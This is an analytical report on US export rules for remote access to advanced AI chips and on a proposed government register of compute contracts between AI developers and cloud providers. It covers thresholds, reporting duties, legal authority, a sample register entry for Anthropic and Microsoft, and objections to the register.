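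### Looking past the direct customer

The bureau adds up the compute at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as a single whole, even if the link is only digital. A data centre therefore cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites assess whether the bureau would combine them, and whether to keep the compute that serves companies from restricted countries separate.

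The customer, however, may be able to split its order between operators. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies, it would have 7,000 H100s, more than nine times the threshold, but no site would exceed 12 million TPP. The bureau could argue that the sites became linked if the developer connected them, but that argument would be weak if the developer used each site for separate experiments. Cedar's 40 contracts posed the same difficulty, since no single provider could see the total.

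The rule also covers indirect access, including through a reseller. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau explains in the rule's preamble that compute counts even when a data centre's customer comes from an unrestricted country, if that customer trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. The compute a contractor in Malaysia used to train a model for a client in Beijing would therefore count, even if nobody in Beijing logged in to the machines.

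The last case, providing models, could be very broad. A start-up in Singapore might train a model for its own purposes on 1,000 rented H100s and later license it to a company in Shanghai, among many other clients. On a literal reading, the chips' supplier would have needed a licence if it had known this was likely. The supplier would need to know about the start-up's future sales as well as its current use of the chips.

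A supplier that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers. These checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country. National Law Review reports that the bureau wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

The ownership checks are broader than the licence test. If a Chinese investor owned 20% of a company headquartered in Singapore, the data centre would have to find this out, but that stake alone would not make the company Chinese under the test. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement as covering any company that Chinese individuals or entities own or control. That is broader than the bureau's wording, under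 which the requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. A supplier that followed Jones Day's description would apply for some licences it did not need.

If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything. Every supplier of these chips therefore has the same reason to ask about end users, so a supplier that asks is less likely to lose the sale to a competitor. A data centre that wants chips has to write contracts that let it provide this information.

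Katten warns that an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can trigger the licence requirement even in an allied country. It recommends clauses that ban resale and use by companies from restricted countries, with rights to audit customers and to suspend or terminate their access. These clauses would help a data centre operator learn who is behind a reseller.

A supplier has the most leverage just before it ships chips. Once the data centre has all the chips it wants, the supplier can do little if the data centre stops answering questions, though the data centre remains responsible for changes in use. The checks also depend partly on what customers reveal, so a company that uses a front company with false ownership papers might pass an honest data centre's check.

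### The older test of half a site's compute

The November rule's preamble includes a second test, which the bureau says has applied since 2023. Under an existing control, suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips that are "for an entity" from a restricted country. The bureau says this includes chips for a data centre where such an entity is the exclusive or primary remote user, defined as using more than 50% of the total compute.

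The two tests can give opposite results, as the table shows for four invented sites in which a single Chinese company rents H100s.

| H100s at the site | H100s that the Chinese company rents | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

The older test is stricter for small sites, since the law firms' accounts give no minimum amount of compute for it. It would also cover some of the divided orders described above. If each of the ten unconnected operators had a site with 1,000 H100s, the Chinese developer would be using 70% of each site. At sites with 5,000 H100s, its share would be 14%, and neither test would apply.

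To apply the 50% test, a data centre's operator has to know the site's total compute as well as the customer's part of it. The result can change even if the customer's contract does not. If a company rents 600 of the 1,000 chips at a site, its share falls from 60% to 40% when the operator installs another 500.

### What the bureau receives and what companies keep

The rule requires suppliers to collect much more information than they have to send to the government. The bureau receives regular reports only on certain shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to prohibited users. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries for any purpose, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments every month.

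| Information | Who has it | Does the bureau receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments to US-headquartered recipients in the five countries | The supplier | Yes, monthly |
| Compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems | The supplier | Yes, if the supplier relies on the exemption for such systems |
| Planned compute above the threshold for companies from restricted countries | The licence applicant | Yes, in the licence application |
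| Checks on a data centre's customers and their owners | The data centre and its supplier | Only if the bureau asks |
| Compute that a data centre rents to other companies | The data centre | Not routinely |

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the monthly reports cover the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, the quantity, the TPP and the date. Suppliers must file by the first business day of the following month.

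If a supplier shipped 20,000 B200s to a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia in March, the bureau would know by the start of April that Microsoft had 720 million TPP of new chips there. Officials would not have to guess a price or convert megawatts to work this out. For these shipments, the bureau gets almost exactly the figures missing from companies' accounts.

But the reports cover chips that suppliers have already shipped, so they do not reveal contracts for later years. They may also leave out the developer that uses the chips. If Microsoft rents the 20,000 chips to OpenAI, the bureau would learn of OpenAI's role only if it asks or if a cloud customer counts as an "additional end user". National Law Review does not explain whether a cloud customer counts. Shipments of the same chips to Norway would normally require no monthly report.

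Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries with a new licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the bureau's summary names only the five. The 2023 rules already required licences for the UAE, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restores earlier country requirements, so Holland & Knight may be describing a restored requirement.

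The exemption for recommender systems covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as those that choose what an online shopper sees next. A system that generates text or images does not qualify. The supplier must tell the bureau who the customer is, how much compute the customer gets and what checks the supplier made. Outside the licensing process, only these reports directly show the bureau how much compute a customer rents.

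A company that rents 5,000 H100s for product recommendations would lose the exemption if it used the same chips to train a language model. Katten found that the rule contradicts itself on recommender systems, because a passage in the preamble gives data centres that serve them only 90 days before they need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

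### Whether the bureau has the legal power

The main legal dispute is whether export controls can cover computing services. In January 2009, the bureau advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In a passage WilmerHale quotes, the bureau reasoned that a service provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For example, when a customer in Shanghai rents an H100 in Tokyo, the chip stays in Tokyo and the customer receives the results of its calculations.

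The new rule is easiest to reconcile with this advice when a supplier ships new chips abroad. That shipment is plainly an export, and export controls often depend on how the recipient will use the goods. The bureau can accept that the later rental is a service and still block the export of chips meant for it.

The bureau's position is weaker once the chips are abroad. If a Japanese operator replaces a Japanese customer with a Chinese one, the chips stay in the same racks and keep the same owner, but the bureau calls this a transfer. According to WilmerHale, the bureau appears to be claiming wider authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 by regulating a service that non-US companies provide.

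The 90-day deadline for existing arrangements may be the hardest part of the rule to defend. An operator that has rented to the same Chinese customer since 2025 has neither moved its chips nor changed their use. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such an operator would break by continuing without a licence. The stated consequence of continuing is "future export restrictions", so the bureau may be relying on operators' need for more US chips to make them comply.

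Congress has considered giving the bureau clearer powers. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau control remote access to technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, but it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

The bureau supported the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the bureau thought it needed a new law. Its support suggests this but does not prove it, because an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. The House vote shows broad political support for restricting remote access but gives the bureau no legal authority.

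Critics also dispute the bureau's account of its older 50% test. The bureau states in the preamble that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where a company from a restricted country receives the chips. If that is right, some suppliers have been breaking the law for three years without realising it, and the bureau says they should report themselves. The Jakarta arrangement, which lawyers had considered legal, might then have required a licence if INF Tech was to use more than half of the data centre's compute.

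Accounts from 2023 support the bureau on the wording but do not show that it had explained this interpretation. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) reports that one of that year's controls covered chips "to or for any company" from the restricted countries. It says the aim was to stop such companies from obtaining chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches, and its account of that control does not mention renting. Together with the 2009 advice, this gave suppliers good reason to think rentals were allowed. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before disclosing anything.

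The US government may be divided over the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this unusual wording as evidence that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

The bureau could still change the rule after the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting mainly on the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Holland & Knight and Jones Day both described the rule on 1 December without mentioning any amendment.

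### Compute that the rule does not cover

The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed in a US data centre have not been exported, and the bureau's definition of a transfer covers only changes within a foreign country. A company from Shanghai could therefore rent 100,000 H100s in Texas without anyone needing a licence under this rule, while renting 758 of them in Tokyo would require one. The January 2024 proposal would have made US cloud providers check such a customer's identity, but it apparently never took effect.

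This difference may exist because the US government can demand records from a data centre in Texas, or order it to cut off a customer, much more easily than it can with one in Tokyo. But without a reporting duty, officials would first have to learn that the customer existed.

The bureau also does not learn any developer's total compute. If a Chinese company rented 100,000 chips in Texas, 700 in Tokyo and 5,000 in Frankfurt, where the operator had obtained a licence, the bureau would have a figure only for Frankfurt. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not from restricted countries, the customer checks mainly have to establish who owns the companies. A data centre in Norway that rented 200,000 chips to Anthropic could satisfy its supplier by showing that no company from a restricted country would use the chips, without stating when Anthropic's contract began or ended.

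## How a register of compute commitments could work

Under the November rule, a data centre has to find out who its customers are, but nobody has to tell the US government how much compute each large developer has ordered. In a commitment register, a public body, or an organisation it trusts, would record who has contracted for how much compute, from whom and for when. Researchers have proposed some parts of such a register, and financial regulators already use others.

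### Customer checks and provider records

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argue that the US government should require cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) schemes like those of banks. A provider would verify who a large customer is and who owns or controls it, and keep the evidence. It would also ask what the compute is for and, where relevant, look into any company the customer sublets it to. It would then watch for changes, such as a larger contract that took a customer over the threshold for checks.

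Egan and Heim would set that threshold in FLOP, because providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert their bills into operations without reading a customer's code or data. They suggested starting at the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. At the March 2026 contract price, $50 million would rent enough H100s for about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft are more than 900 times that $50 million, so the exact threshold makes no difference to the biggest contracts, but it matters much more to universities and start-ups.

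A provider cannot always tell in advance which customers will cross the threshold, because their compute use adds up over time. Egan and Heim say that anyone who needs thousands of scarce chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team first, so the provider often knows the total when it signs the contract. For other customers, they suggest sending warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off access at 100% if the customer has not completed the checks. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

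The provider would keep records on all these customers but report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile. Examples include a company with unclear funding, one with strong links to a country of concern, and one that asked for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models. Officials might therefore never hear about a well-known developer's routine order for 2028.

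Heim, Egan and colleagues would have providers record and check large domestic customers as well as foreign ones. Providers could keep these records for years without reporting them, and officials could request them after an incident to work out whose model was involved. Providers would also verify some of what customers did with the chips. In their 2023 paper, Egan and Heim suggest looking at chip-hours, the type of cluster and how the chips are networked. Customers usually specify the network in their orders, so the contract may already indicate the intended use. A customer who pays extra for very fast links between 50,000 chips probably wants the option of training a large model on them.

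The proposals have limits. A customer can misstate its purpose, and some clouds offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. Heim and colleagues say methods for classifying workloads still need to become harder to fool. Egan and Heim note that some models that might help with biological or chemical weapons need little compute and would fall below any sensible threshold. They also leave open how to treat inference, which a register of contracts would cover.

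A customer could also divide its work among several providers. Egan and Heim would let providers share information about their customers, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. They suggest official guidance, a change in the law, or private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The technique would miss a developer that used a different shell company for each contract, so it depends on the ownership checks. A central register would avoid some of the antitrust difficulty, because providers would report to the government rather than to each other.

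### Reports from both sides

Neither paper proposes a register of future contracts, but one could combine their customer checks with a method that European regulators use for derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. This combination and the deadlines, reporting rules and extra fields suggested below are illustrations, not parts of a published proposal.

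During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators did not know which banks owed money to which others under derivatives contracts. EU rules now generally require both parties to report each contract by the working day after they agree, change or end it. Both reports use the same identifier for the contract and a unique code for each company. The firms that store the reports compare the two versions and flag differences. US rules generally require only one party to report, which is cheaper but leaves regulators without an independent second report for comparison.

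For compute, the provider could create the identifier and write it into the contract. Both parties would then quote it in their reports. A reseller would also list the identifiers of the contracts through which it obtained its chips. In this invented example, Harbor owns the chips, Quill is a reseller, and Hazel and Rowan are developers.

| Contract | Seller's report | Buyer's report |
|---|---|---|
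| H-1 | Harbor supplies 20,000 chips to Quill | Quill receives 20,000 chips from Harbor |
| Q-1 | Quill supplies 12,000 chips to Hazel | Hazel receives 15,000 chips from Quill |
| Q-2 | No report | Rowan receives 5,000 chips from Quill |

Quill bought 20,000 chips but reported selling only 12,000, so officials would have a reason to ask about the other 8,000. The developers' reports seem to account for them. Hazel reported 3,000 more chips than Quill listed for it, and Rowan reported 5,000 under a contract that Quill left out. Hazel's contract may have grown after Quill reported it, and Quill may have forgotten Rowan's contract or wanted to hide it. Officials would not know that Rowan existed if only sellers had to report. If only developers had to report, officials would know about all 20,000 chips but not that they belonged to Harbor.

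This method works less well if neither party to a contract reports it. Had Rowan also failed to report, officials would have known that Quill had chips with no declared user, and Quill could have claimed that the chips were idle. A foreign buyer may also be outside the reach of the law, in which case the register would depend on the seller's know-your-customer (KYC) checks to identify the buyer.

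Honest companies would also file reports that don't match. In the early years of European derivatives reporting, many pairs of reports failed to match, often because the parties had described the same contract differently. In a compute register, one company might count a server with eight chips as one unit and the other might count it as eight. But a register limited to large customers might have hundreds of contracts, compared with the millions that derivatives regulators deal with, so officials could call both companies about each mismatch.

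### When companies would report, and to whom

Signing the contract would trigger the first report. Thirty days is probably enough time to prepare it, but the deadline would have to be earlier if the chips will be available sooner. For a deal like the one for Colossus 1, the report would have to arrive before the developer started using the chips, or it would give no warning.

Later changes matter as much as the original terms. For example, TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that either Anthropic or Lambda can now end most of their contract because Lambda missed the deadline for securing its building. Neither company has given notice, and Anthropic says it does not currently intend to. The contract's price and length have not changed, but the commitment is now much less firm. A register should therefore require a report when a right to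 cancel comes into effect, even if nobody uses it. If either side gives notice, officials should hear within days, because another developer could soon have the chips.

Companies would also report each delivery. This should add little work, because Anthropic's payments to its cloud providers depend on delivery, as Sean notes, and the parties have to agree on what has arrived before one can bill the other. Officials could use these reports to check whether a developer that was due to have 100,000 chips in June actually had them.

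The government could base the reporting requirement on each developer's rolling 12-month compute total, so that no developer could avoid the register by signing short contracts or splitting up large ones. It should not assume that every developer above the threshold is training a model with that much compute. Egan and Heim note that experiments and repeated attempts can bring a project's total compute to two to four times what the final training run uses. A developer that used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total might therefore have trained its final model on a quarter to a half of that.

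Egan and Heim would put their scheme in a new unit of the Commerce Department. That unit could also hold the register and limit access to a small number of named officials. Each company would see only its own entries and any mismatches in them. The unit might publish yearly totals for the whole industry.

### A sample entry

An outsider could already complete several fields of a register entry for Anthropic's contract with Microsoft. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the customer and the people who control it. The chip models appear in the November 2025 announcement, as reported in tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*, and the dates appear in the September draft that Reuters saw. TNOnline gives the latest payments, from the 10 November filing. Egan and Heim's list of KYC requirements covers the identity, ownership and subletting fields, but not most of the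 others.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contract identifier | Empty |
| Customer | Anthropic, PBC, Delaware, US tax number 86-1696045 |
| Who controls the customer | After the share sale, the seven co-founders' company is to hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust can elect most of the board |
| Provider | Microsoft |
| Date signed | Announced in November 2025; dates of later changes unknown |
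| Term | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Payment due regardless of use | At least $47.2 billion, up to $49.2 billion |
| Chip models | Nvidia Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin, as announced in 2025 |
| Number of chips | Empty |
| Power | Up to one gigawatt, as announced in 2025; unclear whether this is IT power |
| Sites | Empty |
| Delivery dates | Empty |
| Delivered so far | Empty |
| Cancellation | Only for a material breach that Microsoft fails to remedy, or for batches it does not deliver |
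| Right to resell | Empty |
| End user | Presumably Anthropic |
| Contracts through which Microsoft obtained the chips | Empty |

The parties, the money and the exit terms are mostly public because investors need them. Most of the empty fields concern the chips. Microsoft would have to disclose the sites and whether it rents any of the capacity from a neocloud, while Anthropic would know best whose workloads run on the chips.

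The ownership field is harder to complete than it looks. Egan and Heim define a beneficial owner as the January 2024 proposal does, by either substantial control or a 25% stake. Anthropic's co-founders would qualify through their votes, although the special share behind those votes gives them no economic stake. Amazon holds an economic stake of roughly 9%, according to Hindustan Times, so it would not qualify by the size of its stake alone. But Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, so an official trying to understand who could influence Anthropic's compute would want to know about the stake.

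The public figures give conflicting estimates of the missing number of chips. One gigawatt of IT power is enough for about 480,000 GB200s, but the minimum payment, which averages about $600 million a month, would rent only about 250,000 at the August 2025 survey price of $3.30 an hour. The estimates may differ because the gigawatt is a ceiling that Anthropic has not yet committed to pay for. The gigawatt could also belong partly to another contract, since tportal describes it as additional to the original $30 billion. Or Microsoft may charge less than the survey price. The two companies could settle the question by reporting the number of chips.

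The payment field also has to allow for a range. ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic's agreements with Microsoft grew by $4.3 billion in November. That is the difference between the old minimum and the new upper amount. The minimum rose by only $2.3 billion, from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion. A register that had only one field for contract value, or that overwrote old figures, would make this kind of mistake easy.

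### Other ways to get the information

A government could choose a different kind of record, or use the powers it already has.

| Option | Does it identify the developer? | Does it cover compute due in later years? | Does it cover chips a developer owns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract register | Yes, if every link in the chain reports | Yes | Only with an additional duty |
| Chip register | Only if the developer owns the chips | Only if it includes orders | Yes |
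| Reports on large training runs | Yes | Only through training plans | Yes |
| Financial disclosure | Sometimes | Partly, mostly in dollars | Partly, mostly in dollars |
| Existing powers to demand information | If officials ask | If officials ask | If officials ask |

A chip register would list advanced AI chips, singly or in batches, with the owner and location of each. The manufacturer would make the first entry, and the owner would update it whenever it sold or moved the chips. Few companies make such chips, so the register would be fairly complete at the start. It would treat Google and Meta, which own most of what they use, the same as companies that rent. Inspectors could visit a building and count the racks, but they cannot confirm today that a provider will deliver 50,000 chips in 2028. A chip register is clearly better than a register of commitments for catching smugglers. The monthly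 reports that the US now requires on certain shipments to five countries are a small step towards a chip register.

But officials would learn little about Anthropic from a chip register, because Anthropic rents almost all its chips. Its TPUs would be listed under Google or a financing vehicle, and its Nvidia chips under Microsoft, SpaceX and others. The owner could add the current user to each entry, but it would have to update the register whenever it moved a customer to different machines, and it might know only the reseller. Officials could check the two registers against each other. If a provider owned 100,000 chips, had signed contracts for 130,000 next year, and hadn't ordered or rented more, it might have promised the same chips twice.

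Reports on large training runs, like those the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would involve fewer companies and much less commercial detail. They would also be closer to the event that most worries safety researchers, the creation of a more capable model, though they would usually come later than contracts. If the danger comes almost entirely from new and larger models, officials may not need to know about the chips that answer customers' questions. But training reports would not be enough if the danger could also come from a developer running a million copies of an existing model as researchers.

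Financial disclosure has the advantage of already existing. Companies face penalties for misleading investors, and anyone can read and check what they publish. Regulators could make it more useful by requiring the largest developers and providers to publish the capacity they expect in each future year. However, the requirement would not cover private companies without a new law, and public figures would reveal more to rivals than a confidential register. Disclosure would also still be timed to meet investors' needs, as it was when Anthropic left its total blank.

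There is a strong case against a new reporting duty. Nobody has shown that a government would do anything useful with a year's warning, and a register without a purpose would be a burden and a security risk. The US government can already order companies to answer questions, through the FTC or under the Defense Production Act, and Epoch AI publishes reasonable estimates for free. But answers to one-off questions go out of date. For example, Anthropic's minimum payment to Microsoft rose twice between late September and 10 November. A government that doubted the benefits of a register could send the same questions to five developers and their main suppliers every quarter for a year or two, then decide whether a permanent register is worth creating.

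### Objections

Developers would worry about revealing trade secrets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell models that compete with Anthropic's, and Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic's warning that these cloud providers already have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". A confidential register need not increase this exposure, because officials want to know about chips and dates more than prices. A company could report the share of a contract it must pay for whether or not it uses the compute, and omit the dollar value unless the contract doesn't specify chips. The government could also exempt the register from freedom-of-information requests.

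These measures would still leave some sensitive information exposed. Delivery dates can be as sensitive as prices, since a rival that knew when a developer's new chips would arrive could guess when that developer's next model might be ready. Even industry totals could reveal information about rivals, because there are so few large developers. If the published total for three companies was 6 million chips, a company with 2.5 million would know that the other two had 3.5 million between them. The government might have to round the totals or publish them after a year's delay.

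The register would also be useful to a thief or a hostile government, because it would show which buildings contained the most valuable chips, who used them and when more were due. A complete list would help an attacker more than scattered news reports, although many of the biggest sites are already public knowledge, and SpaceX advertises Colossus. Governments have lost more sensitive data than this. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. To reduce the damage from a similar theft, officials could store the sites separately from the contracts, or ask companies to keep the addresses and produce them on request. Either approach would slow officials down in an emergency.

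A compute register would involve far fewer customers than the financial crime rules for banks, which critics can point to as an example of high compliance costs. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with those rules in 2022. If a compute register covered 300 contracts, and each side spent 100 hours a year on each contract at $150 an hour, companies would spend $9 million a year. That is about 0.1% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

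The estimate depends on invented inputs and leaves out the government's costs. Egan and Heim expect regulators to know less than the companies they supervise, and warn that a new regulator could come to depend on the industry for expertise. The regulator would also have to be willing to punish companies that don't comply. For more than a decade after US banks first had to report large cash transactions, regulators did not enforce the rule and few banks complied. Reporting increased sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim suggest spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers, which would add to the cost but might uncover contracts that neither party reported.

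Customers could respond by moving to foreign clouds. Under two-sided reporting, a US developer would still have to report a contract with a provider in Norway. It could escape only by moving its headquarters or hiding the contract. But the register would no longer have the provider's report to check the developer's claims against. Foreign developers could avoid reporting altogether by leaving US providers.

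Heim and colleagues think that oversight through providers can succeed only if many countries adopt it. They add that foreign customers, including public bodies, may be less willing to use US clouds that have oversight duties. Egan and Heim suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries with weak safeguards. The United States could ultimately threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to take part, though Egan and Heim would try diplomacy first. The threat would become less effective as other countries learned to make competitive chips, and governments might resent a scheme that let Washington see their companies' plans.

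Chips that a developer owns are the hardest to include because there is no contract to register. If the register left them out, it would cover most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute but miss most of Google DeepMind's and Meta's. It might also encourage developers to buy chips instead of renting them. Egan and Heim's scheme could include in-house compute, but they think the government would probably need additional legal authority to include it. The simplest solution is to treat a company's AI division as a customer. Google would file an entry for the chips it planned to assign to DeepMind, and its total could be checked against the manufacturers' sales records.

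However, no outside company could confirm the split within that total. Epoch AI had to guess DeepMind's share, and Google could move chips from its search engine to DeepMind overnight without signing anything. An internal plan is also easier to abandon than a contract with a minimum payment. Officials would have to treat Google's figures for later years as forecasts, and would need access to its internal usage records to check later whether Google had made them honestly.
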